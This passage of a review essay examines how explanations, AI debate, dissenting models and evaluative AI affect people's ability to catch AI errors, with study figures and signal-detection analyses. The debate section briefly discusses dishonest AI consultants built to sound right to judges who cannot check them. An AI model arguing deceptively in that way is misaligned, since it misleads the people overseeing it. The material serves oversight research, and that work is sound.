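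Even the two significant results are less certain than they look. A simpler comparison in the same appendix puts the gain in accuracy over the answer alone at 7.3 percentage points, with a 95% interval from −2.6 to 17.0, so the gain may be zero. The statistical model gives an odds ratio of 0.72, with an interval from 0.53 to 0.97. Treating all 384 judgments in the two groups as independent gives a similar ratio, 0.74, but an interval from 0.50 to 1.11. Allowing for differences between people usually widens such an interval, so it is odd that the published one is narrower.

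The best-supported finding is that people accepted fewer wrong answers with two-sided explanations than with one-sided ones. This could happen if two-sided explanations only made people less willing to accept any answer, without making them better at telling right answers from wrong ones.

### Doubts that fit any answer

In signal detection theory, an argument against an answer helps a reader tell right answers from wrong ones only if it makes the wrong ones lose more of their apparent soundness. Suppose it makes right answers seem less sound by a and wrong answers by b, both in standard deviations, and the reader's cut-off stays the same. The distance between the two curves then changes by b − a, and c rises by the average of a and b. If a and b are equal, the argument only makes the reader stricter.

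The published averages give rough estimates of how much the second text reduced acceptance of right answers, measured by z(H), and of wrong answers, measured by z(F). In the fact-checking experiment, going from one-sided to two-sided explanations lowered the two measures almost equally, z(H) by 0.51 and z(F) by 0.54, though some of that probably came from hiding the verdict. In the exam experiment, the drops were 0.18 and 0.28, so the second text perhaps affected right answers somewhat less than wrong ones.

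This is not surprising, because Palod and colleagues asked DeepSeek V3 for up to 250 words on why each answer might be correct and up to 250 on why it might be incorrect, whether or not it was wrong. In one problem, the AI had correctly chosen option A as the value of an integral. The argument against this answer listed mistakes that someone might make, such as misapplying a symmetry rule or forgetting to divide by two, but included no claim that the AI had made any of them. Similar warnings would apply to every patient a doctor sees, since X-rays can mislead and notes can contain errors.

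According to a more useful sentence in the same text, the answer would be option B if a certain smaller integral came to −1 instead of 1. This is close to a contrastive explanation because it identifies the step that separates A from B. A reader who could work out the smaller integral could decide between those two options, but Palod and colleagues had deliberately recruited people who were unlikely to manage it.

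There is some evidence that language models' explanations include more evidence against an answer when it is wrong. *Support-Contra Asymmetry in LLM Explanations* (2025) compared models' explanations of their predictions with the words that simple, transparent classifiers counted as evidence for or against those predictions. Explanations of wrong predictions mentioned more of the contradicting words and fewer of the supporting ones than explanations of right predictions did. An overseer could in principle use this difference to help spot errors, but it is a pattern across many explanations, and people may not notice it in a single one.

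An argument is more likely to help people tell right answers from wrong ones if it adds information that the first explanation lacked, as the successful rewrites by Zhu and colleagues did. A useful argument against pneumonia would mention the patient's swollen ankles, which the doctor can examine.

### Disagreement between two models

A second model can supply the opposing argument. Reingold, Shen and Talati (2024) proposed in *Dissenting Explanations* that people be shown an explanation from a model that disagrees with the first one. For example, if model f classifies a hotel review as fake and model g classifies it as real, the explanation of g's answer is a dissenting explanation for f's answer.

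They tested the idea with 178 people, who each judged the same 20 reviews of Chicago hotels. Some reviews were genuine, and the rest came from people who had seen only the hotel's name and website. The first model misclassified 8 of the 20. One group saw only its predictions, and another also saw the words supporting each prediction highlighted. A third group saw all of that plus the second model's opposite prediction, with its own supporting words. A fourth saw the first model's evidence in both directions, with words suggesting a real review in orange and words suggesting a fake one in blue.

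People who saw a dissenting explanation followed the first model's wrong predictions significantly less often than people who saw only its supporting words, but their accuracy did not differ significantly. Reingold and colleagues argue that accuracy would have fallen if people had only become more likely to reject right predictions. But with 12 right predictions and 8 wrong ones, a 15-point drop in the share of wrong predictions accepted exactly cancels a 10-point drop in the share of right ones accepted. The two formats also tied in the fact-checking experiment when the model was right about 60% of the time, as it was on these reviews. A higher threshold for accepting predictions could therefore have left accuracy about the same here too. People who saw the dissenting explanation also agreed with the model less overall and trusted it less than any other group did, as one would expect if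 they had become more suspicious.

The fourth group saw the closest thing to a two-sided explanation from a single system. They also read evidence in both directions, but they followed wrong predictions significantly more often than people who saw the dissenting explanation (p = 0.009), so the extra reading alone doesn't explain the benefit of dissent. However, the second model also gave the opposite verdict, and people may have responded more to that than to the explanation. In the experiments by Lu, Wang and Yin, second opinions reduced overreliance but increased underreliance.

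The researchers chose reviews on which the two models disagreed. Because there were only two possible labels, the second model's explanation supported the right answer whenever the first model was wrong. This would happen less often in practice. In a further test without human participants, the first model labeled 88% of reviews correctly, and an ordinary second model corrected only 40% of its mistakes. On the other 60%, both models gave the same wrong answer, so there was no opposing explanation to show.

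The second model disagreed with the first on 8.7% of reviews, and the published figures imply that the first model was wrong in about 55% of those cases, compared with 12% overall. A doctor would likewise have good reason to recheck any diagnosis that a second, independently built system rejected, even before reading its reasons. Participants in the experiment could not use this clue because the third group saw a disagreement on every review.

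Reingold and colleagues also describe ways to produce disagreement deliberately. In one, they train a second model on a small set of reviews until it gives the opposite answer for a chosen review. With 160 training reviews, this worked 99% of the time, and the second model still classified about 78% of reviews correctly overall. A hospital could use such a method to show its doctors an opposing argument for every patient. But if doctors see a disagreement in every case, they can't use it to tell which cases need more scrutiny, and they again have to judge how convincing the two arguments sound.

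### Adjusting the argument to the reader's trust

If arguments mostly move the threshold, they should help most when a person's threshold is too high or too low. This fits the work of Srinivasan and Thomason, who gave people reasons against the AI's answer when people's trust was high and reasons for it when trust was low.

Each participant answered 30 problems, first alone and then again after seeing the AI's answer and its confidence. Without added explanations, participants' trust in the AI strongly predicted whether they would accept its answer the next time they disagreed with it. Doctors with high trust accepted 26% of its wrong diagnoses, compared with 8% when their trust was lower. Doctors with low trust rejected 68% of its right diagnoses, compared with 40% when their trust was not low.

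When a person's trust was below 5 out of 10, the AI added three or four sentences supporting its answer. In those cases, underreliance fell by 13–31% across three versions of the experiment, and the sum of underreliance and overreliance fell by 9–38%. Showing the supporting text every time was less effective and made the doctors less accurate.

The sum of the two error rates can fall even if people get no better at telling right answers from wrong ones. An overseer with a d′ of 0.8 and a very strict cut-off (c = 1) rejects 73% of right outputs and accepts 8% of wrong ones, a total of 81%. If she moved to the unbiased cut-off with the same d′, she would reject 34% of right outputs and accept 34% of wrong ones, a total of 69%. Showing supporting arguments to people who trust too little, and opposing arguments to people who trust too much, would move both groups' cut-offs towards the middle.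 A two-sided explanation shown to everyone would instead make strict people even stricter, if it works as it seems to have done in the other experiments.

In most of these experiments, the researchers simulated the AI's answers and had GPT-4o write the explanations beforehand. They also ran a test with a real model, Llama 3.1 8B, and 30 people per group. The table gives the results on science questions when trust was low or high and the person's first answer differed from the model's.

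| Measure | No added explanations | Explanations matched to trust |
|---|---|---|
| Right answers rejected, low trust | 65.1% | 44.4% |
| Wrong answers accepted, high trust | 56.4% | 42.4% |
| Sum of both kinds of mistake, low and high trust together | 83.5% | 68.2% |
| Final answers correct, low and high trust together | 58.4% | 67.8% |

The real model may also have given people better information. It answered each question ten times, and its most frequent answer became its recommendation. If any attempts had reached the other answer, the opposing argument came from one of them. Someone with high trust therefore saw an argument against the recommendation only when the ten answers differed. That inconsistency could have been a sign of error, as could disagreement between the two models that judged hotel reviews.

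Such a system gives people different information about the same case depending on how much they trust it. In the hospital example, a doctor with little trust in the AI would read about the fever and the shadow, while a colleague with too much trust would read about the swollen ankles, even though the ankles are equally relevant to the diagnosis for both doctors. Srinivasan and Thomason acknowledge that this selective transparency will not suit every setting.

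## Debate and evidence shown without a recommendation

Most of the explanations described so far came with a verdict from the AI, which the overseer had to accept or reject. A system can also withhold its verdict and help people compare the possible answers themselves. Si and colleagues did this for one of their groups, but they changed the explanation at the same time. Debates between advocates apply the idea more fully, as does a design called evaluative AI.

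### How a debate works

In a debate, two advocates argue for different answers to a question and usually reply to each other. A human judge then decides who is right. Geoffrey Irving and colleagues proposed debate in 2018 as a way for people to supervise AI systems with more knowledge than they have. The advocates can be two copies of one model. In the hospital example, one copy would argue for pneumonia and the other for heart failure. If the first left out the patient's swollen ankles, the second would have a reason to mention them.

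The proposal assumes that it is harder to lie than to refute a lie. If so, an advocate for a wrong answer has to expect the opponent to expose any false claim, and the judge can put some trust in unchallenged claims.

A debate contains two contrastive explanations. One explains why the answer is pneumonia rather than heart failure, and the other explains the reverse. The doctor therefore hears the case for the foil, which the contrasts in the exercise experiment did not include. But if the patient has a clot, both advocates are wrong. The experiments below avoided this problem by making sure one of the two answers was right. Judges also could not score well by accepting whatever they were told, so accuracy is a fairer measure here than in studies where the AI is usually right.

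### Experiments with human judges

*Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions* (Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues, 2022) tested arguments without replies. The questions were about science-fiction stories of about 5,000 words. Writers who knew a story argued for one of two answers in up to 500 characters and chose one to three short passages as support. The 194 judges had only 90 seconds with the story. Some saw nothing else, some also saw the passages for both answers, and some saw the passages and the arguments.

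About half of the questions had a wrong answer that had passed two tests of how tempting it was. On these questions, judges were right 68.0% of the time with the story alone, 73.3% with the passages, and 71.7% with the passages and arguments. The three conditions ranked in the same order on the other questions. The passages improved accuracy, but adding arguments didn't improve it further. Judges were also partly swayed by the number of passages supporting an answer. When they saw arguments, each extra supporting passage raised the share who chose that answer by 4.2 percentage points.

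The writers in the earlier study had not answered each other, so Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues added a round of replies in *Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions* (2022). Sixteen judges, picked for their accuracy, had up to five minutes per judgment and could abstain. They were right 74.8% of the time and wrong 17.5% with passages alone, and right 72.2% and wrong 20.7% when they also saw the arguments and replies. The arguments had no significant effect. When the payment scheme gave judges more reason to abstain if unsure, the ratio of right to wrong answers was the same with and without the arguments.

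Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023), in *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, used similar questions but did not let judges read the story at all. The 19 participants, 12 of them from New York University's student debate team, took turns as advocates and judges. Advocates could quote the story, and the software marked genuine quotations. Judges could ask questions and decided when to stop. The study compared debate with "consultancy", in which the judge questioned a single advocate who had a 50% chance of being assigned the right answer.

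With human advocates, judges were right in 84% of the 154 debates and 74% of the 96 consultancies, a significant difference (p = 0.04). Debates were also shorter, averaging 2.7 rounds compared with 4.0 for consultancies. With GPT-4 as the advocate, judges did no better in debates (78% correct) than in consultancies (80%). GPT-4 quoted much less of the story than the human advocates did, and judges easily saw through its arguments for wrong answers.

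*Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024), published a few months later, found that debate can also help when the advocates are AIs. GPT-4-Turbo wrote 16 versions of each argument, and the experiment used the one that another model call rated most persuasive. A program checked the quotations, and debates and consultancies had the same word limit. Human judges were right 88% of the time after debates, 78% after consultancies and 60% when they saw only the question and the two answers. Judges who questioned the debaters were no more accurate than those who just read a transcript.

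Most overseers already have opinions, unlike readers of an unfamiliar story. To test debate on people with existing views, Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, asked 68 people to judge claims about COVID-19. Half held mainstream views and half were sceptical. GPT-4o argued from research articles and cited them. Accuracy rose from 63.2% to 70.1% with debate and went from 61.4% to 60.0% with consultancy. After the discussion, people with mainstream views were 15.2 points more accurate with debate than with consultancy. For sceptics, the difference was 4.7 points and not significant.

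In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) removed the source texts. Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 debated little-known facts about science and technology, such as the history of supersonic aircraft, from general knowledge. Each participant judged one topic. Accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6% with debate (p = 0.028) and fell from 51.3% to 48.8% with consultancy.

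The evidence for debate in this experiment is weaker than those figures suggest. Judging from those figures, the groups had about 92 and 80 people, too few to rule out chance as the reason for the 9-point gap after the discussion. An accuracy of 57.6% is also not clearly better than guessing, and the debate group had started unusually low, so it might have improved somewhat anyway. Combining several judges' votes, weighted by their confidence, raised accuracy after a debate to 65.3%. Letting judges discuss the debate with each other did not help.

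### Rebuttal, quotations or an easy comparison

The table sets out how the designs differ. The figures for the first experiment cover the half of the questions described above.

| Experiment | Judge's access to the source | Replies | Evidence | Compared with | Accuracy, comparison | Accuracy, debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parrish and colleagues, one turn | 90 seconds | No | Quoted passages | Same passages, no arguments | 73.3% | 71.7% |
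| Parrish and colleagues, two turns | Up to 5 minutes | Yes | Quoted passages | Same passages, no arguments | 74.8% | 72.2% |
| Michael and colleagues, human advocates | None | Yes | Verified quotations | Consultancy | 74% | 84% |
| Khan and colleagues | None | Yes | Verified quotations | Consultancy | 78% | 88% |
| Rahman and colleagues | None | Yes | Cited articles | Consultancy | 60.0% | 70.1% |
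| Carro and colleagues | No source text | Yes | None required | Consultancy | 48.8% | 57.6% |

Replies cannot be the whole explanation, because the two-turn experiment included them and found no benefit. Experiments with language models as judges also suggest that replies matter less than hearing both sides. *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024) compared debate with ordinary consultancy and with "double consultancy", in which the judge reads a separate case for each answer. On easier questions, the judge was right 73.5% of the time with one consultant, 82.2% with two and 82.5% with a debate. On harder questions, the figures were 56.7%, 62.0% and 65.7%. Adding a second consultant accounted for nearly all of debate's gain over a single consultant on the easier questions and more than half on the harder ones. One-turn debates worked as well as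 two-turn debates.

Verified quotations also don't explain why some experiments succeeded and others failed, since judges in both unsuccessful experiments saw real passages. They may still be necessary when the judge can't check the source. Khan and colleagues point out that without them, an advocate could invent a version of the story in which the wrong answer is right.

The clearest difference is in what judges had without the debate. In the unsuccessful experiments, they already had the best passages for both answers and some time with the story, while in the successful ones they had one advocate who might be hiding something. Michael and colleagues found that in 52% of the wrong judgments after consultancy, the judge had failed to get the key evidence out of a dishonest consultant. The judges' problem was the lack of someone with a reason to quote evidence against the consultant's answer,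 rather than a shortage of quotations, since consultants revealed more of the story than the two debaters did together (5.8% against 3.5%). A doctor who can open the patient's notes is somewhere between the judges in the two kinds of experiment.

Debate seems to help people tell right answers from wrong ones when the alternative is an unreliable consultant. The published counts from Rahman and colleagues' consultancies imply that people ended up agreeing with the consultant 84% of the time when it was right and 63% when it was wrong, which gives a d′ of 0.67. With that d′, a judge with no leaning towards the consultant would score about 63%, well below the 70.1% after debates. Debate also did better than the human consultancies run by Michael and colleagues. Dishonest consultants fooled judges 40% of the time, which implies that judges believed honest ones about 88% of the time. The resulting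 d′ of 1.4 would give an unbiased judge 76% accuracy, compared with 84% for debate.

Open consultancy, as *Confirmation bias* (2025) calls it, is a more realistic comparison because the model argues for the answer it selects as correct, not one assigned at random. In the paper's two studies, more elaborate methods of helping human judges had no overall advantage over open consultancy. The paper also reports that no published test known at the time had shown such an advantage with human judges and a leading model. The later experiment by Carro and colleagues does not fill this gap, since its consultants also argued for assigned answers.

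The acceptance rates above show how much this matters. Suppose a consultant is right with probability p and argues for its own answer. With the rates from the human consultancies, the judge's accuracy would be

0.88p + 0.60(1 − p)

Consultancy passes debate's 84% once the AI is right more than about 86% of the time. With the rates from the COVID-19 experiment, that threshold is 70%. Judges would probably also trust a consultant more if they knew it was usually right, so they would accept more of its answers, both right and wrong.

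Advocates of debate can reasonably answer that Michael and colleagues designed consultancy as a worst case, to represent a model that has learned to sound right to people who can't check it. Someone who suspects a system of this has no reason to assume that it argues for what it considers true. Overall accuracy also hides the effect on errors. If the rates stayed the same, judges of debates would reject 84% of the AI's wrong answers and 16% of its right ones, while judges of consultancies would reject 60% and 12%.

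### Evaluative AI

A debate still fixes in advance the answers the judge will hear about. In *Explainable AI is Dead, Long Live Explainable AI!* (2023), Tim Miller proposed letting the user choose them. In his framework, evaluative AI, the system does not necessarily recommend anything, but it may rule out unlikely options or suggest new ones. The user then picks a hypothesis and asks for the evidence for and against it, alone or compared with another hypothesis.

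The doctor could ask about heart failure and see the swollen ankles listed in favour and the fever against. She could then ask the same about pneumonia and a clot. She would name the foil herself, so the system would not need to guess it.

*From Evidence to Decision* (2024) and *Visual Evaluative AI* (2024), which describes a tool for skin-cancer images, calculate the evidence with a measure called weight of evidence. For a hypothesis h and a finding e, it is usually defined as

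weight = log [ P(e if h is true) / P(e if h is false) ]

A positive weight supports the hypothesis, and a negative weight counts against it. In the earlier example, the doctor put the chances of pneumonia, heart failure and a clot at 40%, 40% and 20%, and a shadow on one side was four times as likely with pneumonia or a clot as with heart failure. If the patient does not have pneumonia, heart failure is twice as likely as a clot, so the relative likelihood of the shadow is (2 × 1 + 1 × 4) / 3 = 2. The other rows are calculated the same way.

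| Hypothesis | Relative likelihood of the shadow if true | If false | Ratio | Weight (natural log) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pneumonia | 4 | 2 | 2 | +0.69 |
| Heart failure | 1 | 4 | 0.25 | −1.39 |
| Clot | 4 | 2.5 | 1.6 | +0.47 |

The doctor will see that the shadow also supports a clot only if she asks about a clot or the system suggests one.

People may also not use the evidence. *An Empirical Examination of the Evaluative AI Framework* (2024) found that evidence for and against hypotheses did not improve decisions, and that many participants engaged with it only superficially. Everyone who received evidence from the AI took longer to decide, though their cognitive load did not change.

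### Reporting illegal posts

A larger experiment by Sekwenz, Biswas and colleagues (2026), *AI at the Front Lines of Platform Governance*, had a better result. It studied how people report illegal content on social media. European Union law requires platforms to accept such reports, and the person reporting has to give reasons. The 450 participants, recruited in Germany, scrolled through 12 invented posts, two of them illegal. For each illegal post, they had to choose the provision of German law it broke, explain why and recommend an action such as removal.

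A third of the participants had no AI help. Another third saw a conventional explanation, with one provision highlighted and a short reason for it. The rest used evaluative AI, which highlighted nothing and gave arguments for and against the candidate provisions. Each person with AI help received correct help on one illegal post and faulty help on the other. The faults were of three kinds:

- A near-miss pointed to a wrong but closely related provision, such as incitement to crime when the post was incitement to hatred.
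- An overbroad error pointed to a related provision that stretched the law too far, such as defamation of religion for the same post.
- An out-of-scope error pointed to something irrelevant, such as forging data.

When the AI was wrong, 74.0% of people with evaluative AI chose the correct provision, compared with 46.0% of people with conventional explanations. For near-miss errors, the odds of a correct choice were about 11 times as high with evaluative AI. The advantage was significantly smaller for out-of-scope errors (p < 0.001), but not for overbroad ones (p = 0.165).

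The next table gives those results as percentages. The first three rows are estimates from the published odds ratios and overall accuracy, and they do not include the paper's adjustment for differences between legal cases.

| The AI's help | Correct with conventional explanation | Correct with evaluative AI |
|---|---|---|
| Near-miss | about 23% | about 76% |
| Overbroad | about 44% | about 78% |
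| Out of scope | about 75% | about 70% |
| All errors | 46.0% | 74.0% |
| Correct | 86.7% | 82.0% |

Sekwenz and colleagues write that evaluative AI had an advantage for all three kinds of error, but any advantage for out-of-scope errors must have been small. They also measured how far wrong choices were from the right provision, and found a clear benefit for near-misses and overbroad errors but almost none for out-of-scope ones. Most people probably noticed that a law about forged data had nothing to do with a hateful post. Evaluative AI therefore helped most with plausible errors, which an overseer is least likely to notice alone.

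When the AI was right, people were correct 82.0% of the time with evaluative AI and 86.7% with the other format. The difference was not significant, but the experiment could not show that the two formats were equally good either. When the AI was wrong, evaluative AI raised accuracy by 28 points. If both differences are real, evaluative AI gives higher overall accuracy as long as the AI is right less than about 86% of the time. In the fact-checking and exam experiments, two-sided explanations lost their advantage over one-sided ones once the AI was right about 60% and 64% of the time, respectively. Evaluative AI's gain on the AI's errors was so much larger than its loss on correct suggestions that suspicion of the AI alone is unlikely to explain the result.

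When the AI was right, people also took longer to decide with evaluative AI (a median of 236 seconds) than with a conventional explanation (204 seconds), though the statistical evidence for this difference was borderline.

Other hoped-for benefits did not appear. People with evaluative AI chose better provisions, but two trained raters who scored participants' written reasons on four scales found no reliable differences between the three groups. After overbroad errors, 91.7% of people with evaluative AI recommended a severe action such as removal, compared with 81.5% of people with conventional explanations. That difference was not significant, but it gives no sign that evaluative AI made people's recommendations more proportionate. Nearly everyone in both groups failed to use the option for out-of-scope cases, so the experiment could not compare the groups on that.

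The accuracy comparisons covered only the two groups with AI help, so they do not show whether either format was better than no AI help. Sekwenz and colleagues also excluded people who reported harmless posts. This made the groups more uniform, but it removed the data needed to tell whether one format leads to more false reports.

### Three changes that often come together

The people using evaluative AI saw no verdict, read about alternative provisions and received arguments against the suggested provision. Any of these changes could have helped them, and few studies test them separately.

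An experiment can isolate the effect of hiding the recommendation by giving one group a recommendation with an explanation and another group the same explanation alone. *From Evidence to Decision* included both conditions and a third in which people explored hypotheses themselves. Designers regard the explanation-only format as cognitive forcing, a way to make people think before they accept an answer.

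Even that comparison is imperfect, because an explanation can reveal which answer the AI favours. In the illegal-content experiment, evaluative AI gave its strongest supporting arguments for the same wrong provision that the conventional display highlighted, and often gave only token arguments for the others, so an attentive reader could have guessed its preference. Most people still chose correctly. The highlighting itself may therefore cause many of the errors people make with the conventional display, but the other changes could also explain the result.

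The effect of adding an alternative is easier to isolate. Double consultancy differs from ordinary consultancy mainly in giving the judge a case for the other answer, and it raised accuracy considerably, though only language models served as judges. The human experiments are less clear because moving from consultancy to debate both adds an advocate for the other answer and removes the single verdict.

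Studies have isolated the effect of evidence best. In the one-turn experiment by Parrish and colleagues, every group saw both answers and none saw a verdict, so the gain of about 5 points from the quoted passages came from the evidence or from the time it saved in searching the story. Kim and colleagues also varied only the evidence. Adding links to sources helped people tell correct answers from incorrect ones, even though the AI's answer stayed on the screen.

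Khan and colleagues separated evidence from argument in a further test with GPT-4-Turbo as the judge. The judge was least accurate when the advocates could only argue, more accurate when they could argue and quote, and most accurate when they could only quote. The arguments helped the advocate of the wrong answer more than the advocate of the right one. In the one-turn experiment, people also did slightly better with the passages alone than with the passages and arguments together.

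## The mental effort of checking

To benefit from an explanation, an overseer has to read it, compare it with what she knows and decide whether it is sound. She can avoid this effort by accepting the recommendation. An explanation that contains exactly what she needs may still fail to help, because she has to keep too much in mind to use it or because checking it doesn't seem worth the effort.

### Cognitive load theory

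The educational psychologist John Sweller developed cognitive load theory in the 1980s to explain why some teaching materials are harder to learn from than others. The theory is based on the limits of working memory, which holds information while a person thinks about it. Working memory can handle only a few new items at once, and fewer if the person has to relate them to one another. Existing knowledge eases this limit. A medical student may have to keep fever, cough, phlegm and a shadow on one lung in mind separately, while an experienced doctor recognises them as a single pattern.

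The theory usually distinguishes three kinds of load:

- Intrinsic load comes from the task. It is higher when a person must consider more things together, and lower when they already know the subject.
- Extraneous load comes from poor presentation, such as a screen that shows the explanation in one window and the X-ray in another.
- Germane load is the effort that goes into understanding and learning, such as working out why fluid from heart failure usually appears on both sides.

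Researchers disagree about whether germane load is a separate kind of cognitive load. Relating two diagnoses to the same findings makes the task difficult, but it is also how a doctor understands the case, so the same work could count as intrinsic or germane. Sweller later redefined germane load as the working memory a person devotes to the intrinsic load, and Slava Kalyuga argued in 2011 that the theory needs only intrinsic and extraneous load. Questionnaires don't settle the matter. *Human-centered explanation does not fit all* (2025), for example, measures germane load by asking how an explanation enhanced people's understanding, which is a result of the effort.

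The dispute matters for contrastive explanations because a higher load isn't always bad. The load might be higher because the explanation is badly laid out, or because it has made the overseer think.

### Measuring load

Most studies measure mental effort with participants' own ratings. A common questionnaire, the NASA Task Load Index, asks people to rate how mentally demanding and frustrating a task was, among other things. Another method gives people a simple second task to do at the same time, such as responding to a signal. Slower responses suggest that the main task is using more of their mental capacity. Researchers also record how long people take, but this is hard to interpret. In the fact-checking experiment by Si and colleagues, people took longer with Wikipedia paragraphs than with an explanation, perhaps only because there was more to read.

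These measures can disagree. In *Feeling Easier, Working Harder* (White, Rose and colleagues, 2026), 20 computer science students read six short programs, with access to the chatbot Gemini for three of the programs. A small motor on the shoulder or arm vibrated every few seconds, and the students pressed a button when they felt it. Their reactions were 11.2% slower when they had the chatbot, but they did not rate their workload any differently. Their reactions were still 6.9% slower in the quizzes after those three programs, when the chatbot was no longer available. The analysis excluded moments when students were typing, so typing does not explain the slower reactions.

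Unlike an overseer who is given a ready-made explanation, the students had to write their own questions and switch between the program and the chat. Even so, the result is a reason to be cautious about people's reports that an explanation made their work easier.

### How a contrast changes the load

A contrast can reduce load by leaving things out, such as the cough and the breathlessness when the doctor compares pneumonia with heart failure.

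A contrastive explanation can mention fewer findings, but the reader has to relate each one to at least two diagnoses. If a one-sided explanation for pneumonia lists cough, fever and a shadow on one lung, the doctor has to recall three links, one between each finding and pneumonia. If a contrast with heart failure mentions only the fever and the shadow, she has to recall four, because she must also relate each finding to heart failure. Adding a clot as a third possible diagnosis raises the number to six. A shorter explanation can therefore require more demanding reasoning, especially from someone who doesn't know the links well.

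*Rules or Weights?* (Rawshan, Wang and Lim, 2026) provides some evidence that reasoning about alternatives is harder. Its 340 participants predicted how an AI would classify wines or mushrooms, or changed one feature to change the AI's answer. They were less accurate at the second task, which the researchers attribute to having to reason backwards. Guessing was probably also less likely to succeed at that task, so the accuracy gap does not measure effort alone. Participants also had to find the change themselves, whereas a counterfactual explanation would have supplied it.

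The same experiment suggests keeping both sides of a comparison on the screen. When the explanation was a set of decision rules, people predicted the AI's answers less accurately from memory than when they could see the rules. This did not happen when the explanation gave a weight for each feature.

People may also use less of an explanation when it is demanding. In a smaller study by the same researchers, *CoAX* (2026), 20 students thought aloud while predicting an AI's answers from five features. Many focused only on the features with the largest bars in the explanation, and some ignored the explanation when it confused them. A doctor who sees six links between findings and diagnoses may likewise read only the first one.

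### Weighing effort against benefit

People generally prefer to avoid mental effort. Louise David and colleagues analysed more than 100 studies and found this across a wide range of tasks, according to *Accepting AI's Suggestions Is Harder When You Think* in Communications of the ACM. But people do make an effort when they expect it to be worthwhile.

In *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022) argue that people weigh the effort of checking an AI's answer, or of finding the answer themselves, against what they stand to gain, though not necessarily consciously. By this account, an explanation should reduce overreliance only if it makes checking much easier.

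They tested this with 731 people, most of whom had to decide which of four exits a maze led to. The AI suggested an exit and was right 80% of the time. In some conditions it also showed its path, which crossed a wall whenever the suggestion was wrong.

| What the researchers varied | New participants | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Size of the maze, with or without a drawn path | 340 | The path reduced overreliance only in the largest mazes |
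| Path drawn on the maze or written out ("left, up, right") | 170 | Overreliance was lower with the drawn path, and the written path was no better than none |
| How obvious the wall crossing was | 31 | Nobody accepted a wrong exit if the path turned blue after crossing a wall |
| Bonus of 1 cent or 50 cents for each maze solved | 114 | Overreliance was lower with the larger bonus |
| How much of a 100-credit reward people would give up to see the path | 76 | About 17 credits more in medium mazes than in easy ones, and 19 more for drawn paths than written ones |

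These results fit the account well. The drawn path made little difference in small mazes, which people could solve at a glance, and the written path took too much work to follow. In an exploratory analysis, the drawn path also raised overall accuracy in the largest mazes. Since the AI was usually right, people who had only become more suspicious would probably have become less accurate.

The blue path result is less conclusive than it looks, because only 15 people saw the path and each faced only three wrong suggestions. The mazes were also unusually favourable to explanations, because the path shown for a wrong suggestion crossed a wall. The explanation for a wrong diagnosis may contain only true statements.

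Vasconcelos and colleagues also use their account to explain why explanations did not reduce overreliance in the experiment by Bansal and colleagues. They suggest that people could easily judge the reviews without help, and that the explanations of the logic questions were too complicated. This is plausible, but they proposed it after the results were known.

A contrast could work like the drawn path for the doctor if it points her to one finding she can check quickly, such as whether the shadow is on one side or both. If it gives her a second set of reasons to read, it could be more like the written directions.

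### A worked example

Suppose that 10% of an AI's outputs are wrong, that checking an output gives an overseer a 50% chance of catching an error, and that accepting a wrong output causes a loss of 100. The expected benefit of checking one output is

0.10 × 0.50 × 100 = 5

An overseer will check if the effort of checking is 3, in the same units as the benefit, but not if it is 7. If the AI improves until only 2% of its outputs are wrong, the benefit falls to 1 and the overseer won't check in either case.

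An explanation can change this calculation in several ways. If it halved the effort of checking, from 3 and 7 to 1.5 and 3.5, both overseers would check at the original error rate. In the next table, the effort stays at 3 and 7 and the other quantities change.

| Situation | Expected benefit | Checks if the cost is 3 | Checks if the cost is 7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original figures | 5 | yes | no |
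| The AI's error rate falls to 2% | 1 | no | no |
| The explanation raises the chance of catching an error to 80% | 8 | yes | yes |
| The explanation convinces people that the error rate is 2% | 1 | no | no |

The last row shows how an explanation could increase overreliance even if it made checking easier. People decide whether to check based on how likely they think an error is, and a persuasive explanation makes an error seem less likely. The first overseer would keep checking only if the explanation reduced her effort from 3 to below 1.

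The calculation also assumes that checking never leads anyone to reject a correct output. Suppose it does for 5% of correct outputs, at a loss of 20 each time. At a 10% error rate, this subtracts 0.90 × 0.05 × 20 = 0.9 from the benefit and leaves 4.1. At a 2% error rate, it subtracts 0.98 and leaves 0.02, so checking would be almost worthless even if it took no effort. Someone overseeing a very accurate system therefore needs both an easy way to check outputs and the ability to reliably tell correct ones from errors.

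The loss from a missed error may also fall on someone other than the person checking. A missed clot harms the patient, but the doctor does the checking, often with other patients waiting. She may skip checks that the hospital would want her to make.

### Forcing people to think

Cognitive forcing is meant to make people put in the effort even if they wouldn't choose to, much like the checklists and compulsory pauses that doctors and pilots use. Zana Buçinca, who later led the exercise experiment, and her colleagues tested three versions in *To Trust or to Think* (2021). Depending on the version, people had to click a button to see the AI's suggestion, wait 30 seconds for it, or make their own decision before seeing it.

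The 199 participants looked at pictures of meals, picked the ingredient with the most carbohydrate and chose a replacement with a similar flavour. The AI was right about the main source of carbohydrate 75% of the time. The table pools the three kinds of forcing and compares them with showing the AI's suggestion and explanation immediately.

| Measure | No AI | Immediate explanation | Cognitive forcing |
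|---|---|---|---|
| Main source, AI wrong: accepted its answer | – | 64% | 48% |
| Main source, AI wrong: found the right answer | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Main source, all meals: found the right answer | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| Whole decision, AI wrong: accepted its answer | – | 30% | 26% |
| Whole decision, AI wrong: found the right answer | 18% | 3% | 9% |
| Whole decision, all meals: found the right answer | 17% | 35% | 33% |

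Forcing significantly reduced overreliance when people identified the main source of carbohydrate, but not for the whole decision. When the AI was wrong, people still did much worse with forcing than with no AI. Overall accuracy was about the same with forcing as with immediate explanations, so people must have made about as many new errors when the AI was right as they avoided when it was wrong.

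The published averages imply that people accepted about 72% of right answers about the main source with immediate explanations and 67% with forcing. Their ability to tell right answers from wrong ones (d′) was about 0.2 with immediate explanations and 0.5 with forcing, while their bias toward accepting answers (c) weakened from about −0.5 to −0.2. Forcing therefore seems to have made people stricter. It may also have helped them tell right answers from wrong ones, but these estimates are too rough to be sure of that.

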